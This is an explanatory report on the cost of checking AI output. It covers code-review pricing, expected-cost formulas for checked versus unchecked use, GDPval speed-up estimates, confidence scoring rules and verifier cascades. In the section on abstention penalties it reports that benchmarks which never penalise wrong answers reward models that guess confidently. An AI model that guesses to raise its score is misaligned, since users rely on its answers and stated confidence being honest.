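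Raising Opus from low to medium effort cost 41 cents for each extra wrong patch it caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30 for each. Haiku at high effort caught almost as many wrong patches as Opus at medium for about 8% of the price, though the sample is too small to show that they are equally good.

About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fails the stricter ones. At that rate, 83% of patches would be correct without any review, compared with 91% of those Opus accepts at medium effort. About 65% of its rejections would be justified, a much higher share than for the citation checkers, because wrong patches are more common and false alarms are rarer. However, the false alarm rate comes from a small sample, in which Opus wrongly rejected two of 35 correct patches, and the true rate could be as high as 19%.

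The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that examined the original task description judged that the description didn't require the behaviour the stricter test checks. Opus at medium effort accepted 17 of those 32, but only one of the six patches that clearly broke a stated requirement. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect in its comments, so a company that reads only the verdict would miss the warning.

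Commercial reviews can cost far more. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* gives a typical price of $15 to $25 per pull request for a service in which several agents look for bugs and check one another's findings. That is at least 150 times what Opus cost per review at medium effort, although the Django patches were probably simpler than many pull requests. At $100 an hour, $20 pays for 12 minutes of a developer's time. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a review takes about 20 minutes on average, and the company's engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms, if engineers reliably mark the bad findings, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the service misses.

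### Asking only whether something is wrong

A checker can report only that an output contains an error, or it can list every faulty passage. The first is quicker because a language model writes one token at a time and the shorter answer takes fewer tokens. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, measured the difference with a small model that lists the unsupported passages in a coding agent's report, such as a claim that all tests passed when the log shows two failures.

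The model always starts its answer with the same seven tokens, which introduce a list of errors. The next token either closes the list, which means there are no errors, or opens the first entry. Gong and Chen included the seven tokens in the model's input and stopped it after the next one. On 2,015 reports, this cut processing time by 85%, from 446 seconds to 68, and the F1 score stayed at 83.4%. A few individual decisions changed, but the errors nearly balanced out.

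The saving is in time on the company's own hardware. Total tokens fell by only 0.9%, because most of them are in the report and the evidence, which the model has to read either way. A customer who pays by the token would save about 5%, even if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

If the checker only raises an alarm, the user still has to find the fault, decide whether it is real and correct it. For the reply about returning a laptop, the employee's check would still take the full four minutes. A false alarm takes just as long, because the employee has to read the entire reply to confirm that nothing is wrong. If the checker quotes "60 days", the employee can go straight to that line. They may then stop there and overlook a second error, much as students missed more wrong answers when the key facts were highlighted.

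The model can also stop after quoting the first faulty passage instead of listing every one. In Gong and Chen's test, this took 52% less time and gave a usable location for 861 of the 875 alarms, compared with 874 for the full list.

Asking the model only for an alarm, rather than a list of suspect passages, should save less time when errors are rare. An empty list is almost as short as an alarm, so most of the saving must have come from the 43% of reports that the model flagged. If it had flagged only 10%, the full list would have added little time. An alarm is enough if the system simply discards each flagged output and generates another, but if a person has to investigate each flag, the list is usually worth the extra fraction of a second.

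## The expected cost of generating, checking and correcting

A company that needs a report can use a model's draft as it is, have a person check the draft first, or have a person write the report. The cheapest option depends on four quantities that one formula combines: how often the model is wrong, the cost of an error, the cost of a check, and the share of errors a check catches.

### Adding up the costs

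Without a check, the company pays the generation cost, G, for every report and suffers the loss from an undetected error, L, on the share p that are wrong:

unchecked use = G + p·L

A check adds the verification cost, V, to every report. What follows depends on the detection rate, d, the false alarm rate, f, and the redo cost, H:

| Report | Reviewer's decision | Share of reports | Further cost |
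|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject | p·d | H |
| Wrong | Accept | p·(1 − d) | L |
| Acceptable | Reject | (1 − p)·f | H |
| Acceptable | Accept | (1 − p)·(1 − f) | None |

Multiplying each share by its further cost and adding the results gives

checked use = G + V + p·d·H + (1 − p)·f·H + p·(1 − d)·L

Manual work simply costs H.

The formula for checked use has the same form as the expected cost of a classifier's errors, with the reviewer as the classifier. But deciding whether a message in a support inbox is urgent completes the task, while a reviewer who rejects a generated report still has to write a replacement, so free-form output needs separate cost terms for checking and redoing.

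Checked use is cheaper than unchecked use when

p·d·(L − H) > V + (1 − p)·f·H.

The left side is what the check saves by catching errors, and the right side is the cost of the check and its false alarms. If an undetected error costs less than redoing the work, the left side is negative. Even a free and perfect check would then lose money if the company redoes every report the check rejects.

### A worked example

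Suppose it costs $1 to generate a report, $86 to check it and $361 to write it by hand. Suppose also that 10% of the model's reports are wrong, and that the reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. Then

unchecked use = $1 + 0.10 × L

checked use = $1 + $86 + 0.08 × $361 + 0.045 × $361 + 0.02 × L = $132 + 0.02 × L.

Of the $132, $86 goes on checking, $29 on redoing wrong reports and $16 on redoing good ones. The best choice depends on L:

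| Loss from an undetected error | Unchecked | Checked | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $51 | $142 | $361 |
| $5,000 | $501 | $232 | $361 |
| $20,000 | $2,001 | $532 | $361 |

Unchecked use is cheapest when L is below about $1,640, checked use is cheapest when L is between about $1,640 and $11,440, and manual work is cheapest when L is above about $11,440.

The detection rate has a large effect on the upper limit, because at high stakes most of the cost of checked use comes from the errors the reviewer misses:

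| Detection rate | Checked use is cheapest when L is between |
|---|---|
| 40% | $2,920 and $4,060 |
| 60% | $2,070 and $5,900 |
| 80% | $1,640 and $11,440 |
| 95% | $1,440 and $44,690 |

If the reviewer catches less than about 32% of the errors, checked use is never the cheapest choice.

A quicker check can easily cost more than it saves. In the CSIRO experiment, explanations cut checking time by almost half but lowered the detection rate to 40% and the false alarm rate to 2%. A tool with those rates that reduced V from $86 to $43 would be the cheapest option only when L was between about $1,600 and $1,680. Below that range, skipping the check is cheapest, and above it, the slower check is.

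If a more accurate model got only 2% of reports wrong, checked use would be cheapest when L was between about $6,840 and $62,630. Checking would cost nearly the same as before but find a fifth as many errors, so each error would have to cost more to justify checking.

### If people make mistakes too

The most important assumption in the formula is that manual work is always right. If people instead get 3% of manual reports wrong, manual work costs $361 + 0.03 × L. Checked use also becomes slightly worse. The reviewer redoes 12.5% of the reports and gets 3% of those wrong, which raises the share of wrong reports that reach the user from 2% to about 2.4%.

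Since 2.4% is less than 3%, manual work is now never the cheapest choice, however large L is. The turning point is a human error rate of about 2.3%. On cost grounds, the usual advice to keep people in charge of the most important work therefore holds only if they make fewer errors working alone than they would let through when checking the model. Having a second person check the manual work would reduce its errors but raise its cost.

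The formula also assumes that the company discards a rejected report and starts again, but it can often repair the report for less. METR's reviewers estimated that repairing code that had passed its tests would take about a third of the original developers' time. If fixing a wrong report costs a third of H, checked use becomes about $19 cheaper per report.

The formula uses the same L for every error, but the errors reviewers miss may differ from those they catch. If reviewers catch absurd figures and miss plausible ones, L in the formula for checked use should be the average loss from plausible errors. An average over all errors could be too high or too low.

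### GDPval's estimates of V and H

The $86 and $361 in the example are averages that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for 220 tasks from 44 occupations in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The experts who supplied the tasks reported how long each one takes, and other experts checked these estimates. The average was 404 minutes, or $361 at the median wage for each occupation. Software recorded how long graders took when they first assessed a task, and the average was 109 minutes, or $86.

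Both figures are rough. Another table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same tasks and a median of 5 hours, so a few very long tasks have a large influence on the average. The 109 minutes was spent comparing the model's work with a human version, which a reviewer in an office wouldn't have. Reading one version should be quicker than reading two, but judging it may be harder without the other.

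Patwardhan and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much time a model saves. An expert reviews the model's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the task by hand. If M is the time the model takes, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand and w the model's win rate against human work, one attempt takes an average of

M + R + (1 − w)·H.

For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so the expert is 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. The formula has no term for L because it assumes the reviewer never accepts bad work.

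The expert can also ask the model to try again before giving up. With up to n attempts, the average time is

(M + R)·(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿ·H,

and with no limit on attempts it approaches (M + R)/w. The same formulas work for costs in dollars. These are the published results, where a number below 1 means that the model makes the task slower or more expensive:

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, no review | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, unlimited attempts | Cost ratio, no review | Cost ratio, one attempt | Cost ratio, unlimited attempts |
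|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 produces a file 90 times as fast as a person, but it saves an expert just 11% of their time once review and rework are counted.

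One attempt saves time if M + R + (1 − w)·H is less than H, which means that

w > (M + R)/H.

Measured in time, the break-even win rate for GPT-5 is 113.5/404, or about 28%. Measured in money, it is about 24%, because the average cost of a review is a smaller fraction of the average cost of the task. The same break-even rates apply when attempts are unlimited. Below the break-even rate, each further attempt wastes more time on average, which is why retrying makes GPT-4o's result so much worse.

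### Why retries may disappoint

The figures for unlimited attempts assume that a model has the same chance of success on every task. Suppose GPT-5 wins 70% of the time on half the tasks and 8% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 39%, but an expert who kept trying until the model succeeded would need an average of about seven attempts per task, not 2.6. The speed-up would fall from 1.39 to about 0.5.

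A sensible expert would stop sooner. After one failure, the chance that the task is one of the easier ones drops from 50% to 25%, so the next attempt has only about a 23% chance of success. This is below the break-even rate of 28%, so the expert should do the task by hand. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their formula may understate the model's usefulness, because a real user would improve the prompt after each failure and review later attempts faster.

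The speed-up from one attempt depends on whether the model wins mostly on short tasks, but not on how wins are spread across tasks of the same length. The models tested in GDPval had their highest win rates on tasks that take people under two hours. Suppose half of the tasks take 100 minutes and the model wins 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speed-up is 1.03 instead of 1.12.

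An automated grader could in principle reduce the review time, but the one that Patwardhan and colleagues built chooses the better of two pieces of work. To use it in place of a reviewer, a company would first need a human version of the work, which would make the model's version unnecessary. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. It was less reliable on work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it was itself based on GPT-5.

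### Counting only unusable work as an error

In GDPval's formula, the expert redoes everything that loses to the human version, including work that was good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losses by severity. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. About 26% were "bad", or unfit for use, and about 48% were "acceptable but subpar". In the other 23%, the second expert thought the model's version was better.

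If the expert redoes only the bad and catastrophic work, the share to redo falls from 61% to 0.61 × 0.29, or about 18%. One attempt then takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.18 × 404 = 185 minutes, and the speed-up rises from 1.12 to about 2.2. The choice of error definition therefore matters more here than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

This estimate is approximate, because nobody rated the wins in the same way, and a model's version can win without being usable. If 10% of GPT-5's wins were also unusable, the speed-up would be about 2.0. Experts also disagree about severity, and some acceptable work would need minor repairs. Repair time depends on the fault. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report broken formatting in 5.1% of GPT-5's outputs, missing content in 5.4% and factual errors in 2.2%. An expert can often fix a layout in minutes, but may need hours to research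 and write a missing part.

Catastrophic errors could cancel out the saving. They make up about 3% of losses, or 1.8% of GPT-5's outputs. If reviewers catch 80% of them, about one output in 270 reaches the user with a catastrophic error. If each of these errors costs $100,000, they add $366 to the average cost of an output, more than the $361 it costs to do the task by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such costs.

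### Newer models

Win rates have since more than doubled. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the share of GDPval comparisons that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had won or tied by April 2026. These figures should be comparable with GPT-5's 39.0%. The original paper defines w as wins alone, but the 39.0% probably includes ties, because TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports 38.8% for GPT-5 alongside the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, which counts both wins and ties.

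With GPT-5's generation time and cost, and the same times for review and manual work, one attempt gives:

| Model | Wins or ties | Speed-up | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Review takes 30% of the total time with GPT-5 and 62% with GPT-5.5. Even a model that never lost would give a speed-up of only 3.6, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on each review. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5.5's speed-up to 3.4, almost as much as making the model perfect. For well-specified tasks like these, faster checking would now help about as much as better output, provided it doesn't lower the detection rate.

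More recent results can't be used in the formula. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects, but the formula can't use a gain without the starting win rate. In Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra is about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on another adaptation of GDPval. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a 45-point gap means the lower-rated model should win about 44% of comparisons between the two. This helps a buyer choose between them but doesn't show how often an expert would have to redo the work.

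### When the reviewer chooses how hard to look

The calculations so far treat V and d as fixed, but a reviewer can spend more or less time on a check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. A worker either does a task by hand or delegates it to an AI system and then chooses how much effort, s, to put into checking. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task, though they may fail at it too. The model has no false alarms.

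More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. One formula that the researchers use for the detection rate is

d(s) = 1 − e^(−αs),

where α measures how good the worker is at checking and s runs from 0 to 1. If α is 2, a quarter of the maximum effort catches 39% of errors, half catches 63%, three quarters catches 78% and full effort catches 86%.

The same curve can be applied to the $361 report. Suppose that a 109-minute review catches 80% of errors, that detection follows the curve as the time changes, and that the false alarm rate stays at 5%. The reviewer should stop when another minute would cost more than it saves:

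| Loss from an undetected error | Best review time | Detection rate | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 51 minutes | 53% | $147 |
| $5,000 | 146 minutes | 88% | $222 |
| $20,000 | 244 minutes | 97% | $299 |

With a fixed review of 109 minutes, manual work was cheapest once L passed $11,440. If the review length can be adjusted, manual work is cheapest only when L is above about $62,600. This higher threshold relies on the assumption that a long enough check finds almost every error. If one error in ten were impossible to detect, those errors alone would cost $200 per report when L is $20,000, and manual work would probably be cheaper.

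### When the worker and the institution disagree

Huang and colleagues then ask whose costs the worker is minimising. In their main illustration, a success is worth 8 units to the worker and a failure costs 6. For the institution, a success is worth 14 and a failure costs 12, and it bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The worker succeeds on 75% of tasks by hand and the AI on 65%. For a worker who spends 2 units of effort on a task done by hand, their equations give:

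| Choice | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Unchecked AI | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI with a skilled check | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The skilled checker has an α of 1 on a slightly different detection curve and catches 59% of the AI's errors. Using the AI benefits both this worker and the institution. A worker who can't detect errors also prefers to use the AI, because for them the effort saved outweighs the extra failures, but the institution loses 2 units. This worker is making the best choice for themselves, not being lazy or overestimating the AI.

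Small differences between workers can produce large differences in behaviour. A worker's expected benefit changes linearly with the share of tasks they delegate, so the best share is nearly always none or all. In the illustration, a worker who can't check does everything by hand if a task takes 1.39 units of effort but delegates everything if it takes 1.41, which lowers the value to the institution from about 7.1 to 4.9. The change from unchecked to checked use is more gradual, because the best amount of checking rises from zero. Real workers may also switch less sharply, and the researchers show that the jump becomes smooth if delegation gets steadily more burdensome as the share delegated grows.

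For the same reason, a better AI system can leave the institution worse off. If manual work takes 1.2 units of effort and the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 67%, a worker who can't check the AI's output switches from manual work to the AI. The value to the institution then falls from 7.1 to 5.4.

One possible remedy is a bonus for success, but it can cost the institution more than it saves. The worker in the table would prefer manual work to unchecked AI only if the bonus exceeded 6 units per success. The institution would then pay about 4.5 units per task on average to recover 2 units. If it can observe the effort workers put into checking, it could reward that effort instead. Huang and colleagues find that this makes checked use more common, though the benefit still depends on how many errors the worker can find.

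Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using clinicians who read chest X-rays with and without an AI system. One clinician correctly identified all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. Under the model, this clinician's estimated detection rate is 9%, but that estimate depends on a difference of one case. Out of only 38 cases, the clinician with the AI got 15 right and the AI alone got 14. The researchers present the estimate as an illustration of the method, not as a test of their theory.

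### The futzing fraction

A simpler calculation comes from a blog post by a programmer, *The Futzing Fraction* (2025). "Futzing" is the time a user spends writing prompts, waiting, checking answers and trying again. The futzing fraction is

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P·H),

where W is the time to write a prompt, I the time the model takes, C the time to check an answer, E the price of the model converted into working time, P the chance that an answer is good enough, and H the time to do the task by hand. A result above 1 means that using the model takes longer than doing the work.

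The post's example is a 45-minute task with five minutes of prompting, one minute of waiting, five minutes of checking and a negligible fee:

| Average number of attempts | P | Futzing fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.22 |

Apart from W and E, this formula is the reciprocal of GDPval's formula for unlimited attempts. GPT-5's speed-up of 1.39 therefore corresponds to a futzing fraction of 0.72. GDPval leaves out the time to write a prompt. If that took 20 minutes per attempt, GPT-5's break-even win rate would rise from 28% to 33%.

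The post argues that people will underestimate C and overestimate P because they remember the one prompt that saved four hours and forget the many ten-minute failures. C also includes other people's time. If a junior programmer believes a wrong answer and builds on it, a senior colleague may have to fix the result. The post recommends setting a time limit before starting, which is good advice because time already lost is no reason to continue.

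The claim that P starts at 50% and only goes down looks too pessimistic now, at least for well-specified tasks like GDPval's. A larger weakness is that the futzing fraction counts only the time spent finding errors and has no term for errors the user misses, so a user who hardly checks can have an excellent fraction. The fraction is a useful test of whether a tool saves time on low-stakes work, but a company needs the full formula when L is large.

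### How many outputs people can check

Average costs can also hide a limit on volume. If a company checks everything, it can't use more outputs than its reviewers have time for:

checked outputs per week = reviewers' minutes per week / minutes per check

A reviewer who spends 109 minutes checking each GDPval task can check 22 in a 40-hour week. One copy of GPT-5, taking 4.5 minutes per task, could produce more than 500 in the same time, and the company could run many copies at once. If the reviewer also redoes the rejected work, they finish about seven tasks a week with GPT-5 and 14 with GPT-5.5, compared with about six by hand.

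A budget in dollars has a similar effect. If a report costs $1 to generate and $86 to check, $8,700 pays for 100 checked reports. Halving the checking cost would pay for 97 more, while halving the generation cost wouldn't pay for one more.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse this limit for AI systems that search for new knowledge, such as proofs or molecules. The system generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the system trains on those it accepts. When checking a candidate costs much more than generating it, the checking budget determines how fast the system can make discoveries.

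The search's results also become harder to check as it succeeds, because new discoveries become rarer. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of valid candidates and 2% of invalid ones, and half of all candidates are invalid. If 20% of candidates are valid and new, about 5% of the new material the system accepts is wrong. If only 1% are valid and new, because the other valid candidates repeat earlier discoveries, more than half of the new material it accepts is wrong. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. To avoid it, the system has to devote more resources to checking each candidate while also needing more candidates to find anything new.

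## Choosing which outputs to answer, check or withhold

A company whose reviewers can't check everything should send them the outputs that most need checking. For classifiers, Chow's rule selects them by comparing each item's chance of error with the costs of errors and reviews. The same rule works for free-form output only if the system can estimate how likely each answer is to be right, which is harder for sentences than for labels.

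### Use, check or redo

In the example of the $361 report, suppose an undetected error costs $5,000, and let q be the probability that a particular report is right. The company has already paid to generate the report, so its remaining expected costs are:

use it unchecked: 5,000 × (1 − q)

check it: 104 + 1,271 × (1 − q)

write it by hand: 361

The cost of checking is based, as before, on an $86 review that catches 80% of wrong reports and rejects 5% of good ones. The company should use the report as it is if q is above about 97%, check it if q is between 80% and 97%, and write it by hand if q is lower.

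Suppose 60% of the reports have a 1% chance of being wrong, 30% have a 10% chance, and the other 10% have a 64% chance. The average error rate is still 10%, but the company pays about $136 per report, compared with $232 if it checked them all. This saving depends on accurate probabilities. If the system estimated a 1% chance of error for every report, the company would check none of them and pay an average of $501 per report.

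### Confidence in an open answer

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop, and the model might give any of these replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "60 days" | 40% |
| "30 days" | 25% |
| "You have 30 days" | 20% |
| "Thirty days" | 15% |

The most likely string is "60 days", at 40%, but the most likely meaning is 30 days, at 60%. A company that answers only when confidence is above 50% would withhold an answer if it measured confidence in strings, but would reply "30 days" if it measured confidence in meanings.

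Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, prove that the best answer is any wording of the most likely meaning, and that the relevant confidence is the total probability of that meaning. This follows because the cost of an answer depends on whether its meaning is right, not on its wording. The result explains why confidence scores based on meanings worked better in earlier experiments.

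A system can estimate this probability by generating several answers and counting how many agree. It has to decide which answers mean the same thing, which is difficult when one answer adds or omits something. Answers can also agree and still be wrong. For example, a model that learned an outdated returns policy may answer "60 days" every time, which would give a score of 100%. The company therefore has to compare the scores with labelled answers and adjust the scores if necessary.

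Two long answers to the same prompt, such as two versions of a biography, almost never have the same overall meaning, so Bouchard and colleagues scored each claim separately. They generated ten more answers to each prompt and measured how strongly those answers supported each claim. With the best scoring method for each model and dataset, a correct claim outscored a false one in 67% to 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the scores were poorly calibrated, so they can't be used as q in a cost formula, but they can help a reviewer decide which claims to check first.

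### The penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

A test can encourage a model to abstain at the right times. Alongside a theorem linking text generation to classification, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show how to set the penalty in a scoring rule like AA-Omniscience's, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus k points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q expects to score

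q − k × (1 − q)

if it answers. This is above zero when q > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test should therefore set k = t/(1 − t):

| Required confidence, t | Penalty, k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3. With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess never scores lower than an abstention, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

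The penalty corresponds to the prices of error and abstention. If an error costs $20 and an abstention costs $4, answering is cheaper when 20 × (1 − q) < 4, that is, when q is above 80%. In general,

t = 1 − price of abstention / price of error

k = price of error / price of abstention − 1.

Here k is 4. As with a classifier's cutoff, only the ratio of the costs matters. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which implies that an error costs twice as much as an abstention. On that benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more wrong ones, so Gemini is the better choice once an error costs more than about 1.5 times as much as an abstention.

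A model might behave differently if it knew the penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Without any mention of a penalty, their published scores imply these results:

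| Model | One answer: right | One answer: wrong | With safeguard: right | With safeguard: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. It also can't catch an error that the model makes twice.

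Stating a penalty of one point in the prompt made the models more cautious even without the safeguard. Grok 4's score under that penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour on a test that states one may not carry over to ordinary use. They also consider it impractical to base a benchmark's penalty on real harm, because harm varies between users. A company that deploys a model for one purpose doesn't have this problem, so it can calculate the threshold t from its own costs, put it in the prompt, and check on labelled questions whether the model follows it.

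### Testing confidence without knowing the prices

A developer who doesn't know its users' error and verification costs can test a model's confidence over a range of possible costs, usually with a risk-coverage curve. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence and accepts more and more of them, starting with the most confident. Coverage is the share of answers accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among those accepted. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises the result, and a smaller area is better.

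AURC depends only on how a system's confidences order its answers, so two systems can have the same AURC but lead to different costs. Suppose systems A and B give the same 100 answers. In one half, 45 of the 50 answers are right, and in the other half 25 are. A reports confidences of 90% and 50% for the two halves, which is accurate, while B reports 99% and 95%. Both order the answers the same way, so they have the same AURC. If an error costs $20 and handing a question to a person costs $5, the user should accept answers with a confidence above 75% and hand over the rest. With A, the user accepts the better half and pays $350 in total. With B, the user accepts everything and pays $600.

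Estienne and colleagues' alternative, ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), averages the user's cost over many possible rejection costs. Set the cost of an error at 1 and let γ be the cost of rejecting an answer. A user who trusts the stated confidence q rejects the answer and pays γ if 1 − q is greater than γ. Otherwise the user accepts it and pays 1 if it is wrong. If every γ between 0 and 1 counts equally, integrating over them and scaling the result gives

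cost of a right answer = (1 − q)²

cost of a wrong answer = 1 + q².

This version is ECUAS₁. For open answers, it equals the error rate plus the Brier score, a standard measure of how far stated probabilities are from what happened. ECUAS₀ gives more weight to low rejection costs, where errors are relatively expensive:

cost of a right answer = 1 − q

cost of a wrong answer = (1 − q) − ln(1 − q).

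A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 1.98 under ECUAS₁ and 4.6 under ECUAS₀, whose penalty has no upper limit. Estienne and colleagues recommend ECUAS₀ where a confident error could do serious harm. Under both versions, a system that always reports zero confidence gets a score of 1, because the user rejects every answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | Same | Same |
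| ECUAS₁ | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| ECUAS₀ | 0.59 | 1.01 |

By ECUAS₀, system B is slightly worse than having no answers at all.

ECUAS is a proper scoring rule, so a system can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. For any single rejection cost, reporting the true probability leads the user to the decision with the lowest expected cost, and no other report can lower it. The same is true of a weighted sum over many rejection costs. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives an expected ECUAS₁ of 0.64, while reporting 90% gives a worse score of 0.73.

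Estienne and colleagues first tried the measure on classifiers, scaling it so that always reporting the class frequencies scores 1. The large image classifier VGG19 was badly overconfident on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Calibrating its confidence scores cut ECUAS₀ from 0.97 to 0.50, while AURC worsened slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092. A GPT-2 classifier of news articles made 22% fewer errors than the baseline, but its confidence scores cancelled out that advantage, leaving its ECUAS₀ at 1.00.

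For generated answers, they used 455 trivia questions and labelled the answers by hand, because automatic labels were often wrong and changed the rankings. They compared three sources of confidence: the probability of the exact text, the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether its answer was right, and a number that the model stated. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

| Source of confidence | Error rate | AURC | ECUAS₁ | ECUAS₀ |
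|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 6.4% | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.213 |
| Probability of "True" | 6.4% | 0.031 | 0.117 | 0.449 |
| Stated number | 5.9% | 0.016 | 0.113 | 0.503 |

AURC is nearly the same for the exact-text and stated confidences, but ECUAS₀ is more than twice as high for the stated ones. The small differences in ECUAS₁ may be due to chance, since the error rates come from only 29 and 27 wrong answers. The exact-text method may do well here because trivia answers are short and have few possible wordings. In longer answers, the probability of one exact text would be tiny even if the answer was certainly right.

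AURC remains useful to someone who will choose a cutoff by testing it on labelled data, because that person only needs confidence scores that rank the outputs well. Estienne and colleagues accept this limit on their own measure. They also warn against comparing two systems only by the quality of their confidence scores when the systems give different answers, because one system's errors may be easier to spot.

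### Cheap checks first

Confidence scores can also decide which checker an answer goes to. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) describe a cascade from a small model to a large one to a human expert. It aims to minimise

share of wrong answers returned + λ₁ × computing cost + λ₂ × share sent to the expert.

If an error costs $20 and the expert costs $4, then λ₂ is 0.2 and λ₁ is 0.05 per dollar of computing. The researchers convert raw confidence into a probability with 100 labelled examples. The cascade calls the expert when its estimate of confidence is uncertain rather than when confidence is low, which looks doubtful. If the large model is consistently right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, the cascade may return its answer, whereas Chow's rule would send the question to the expert. The cascade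 was usually more accurate than a single model and reduced cost, but the tests used multiple-choice questions.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, set separate limits on the two kinds of mistake a checker can make. Their method, OMVV, has several cheap verifiers and an expensive "oracle", whose verdict it treats as the truth. For each answer, the method:

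1. picks one cheap verifier, favouring those that have done well for their price;
2. combines that verifier's score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with this one;
3. accepts the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and asks the oracle if it falls in between.

The method also sends a small random sample of the clear cases to the oracle. Otherwise, wrong answers with high scores would go undetected. The method then uses the oracle's verdicts to adjust its thresholds. With a 20% limit on accepting wrong answers, the upper threshold rises by 0.8 of a step when the method has accepted a wrong answer and falls by 0.2 of a step when it has held one back. These changes balance when the method accepts one wrong answer in five. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that both error rates stay within a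 small margin of their limits, even if the questions change over time, and that this margin shrinks as verdicts accumulate.

In the tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem. The cheap verifiers were two small Qwen models that cost 0.1 and 0.2 per answer, with the oracle's price set at 1. Both error limits were 20%. On 400 mathematics problems, the results were:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Oracle used | Cost per answer |
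|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller verifier only | 77% | 8% | 27% | 0.37 |
| Larger verifier only | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0.34 |
| OMVV | 16% | 19% | 20% | 0.31 |

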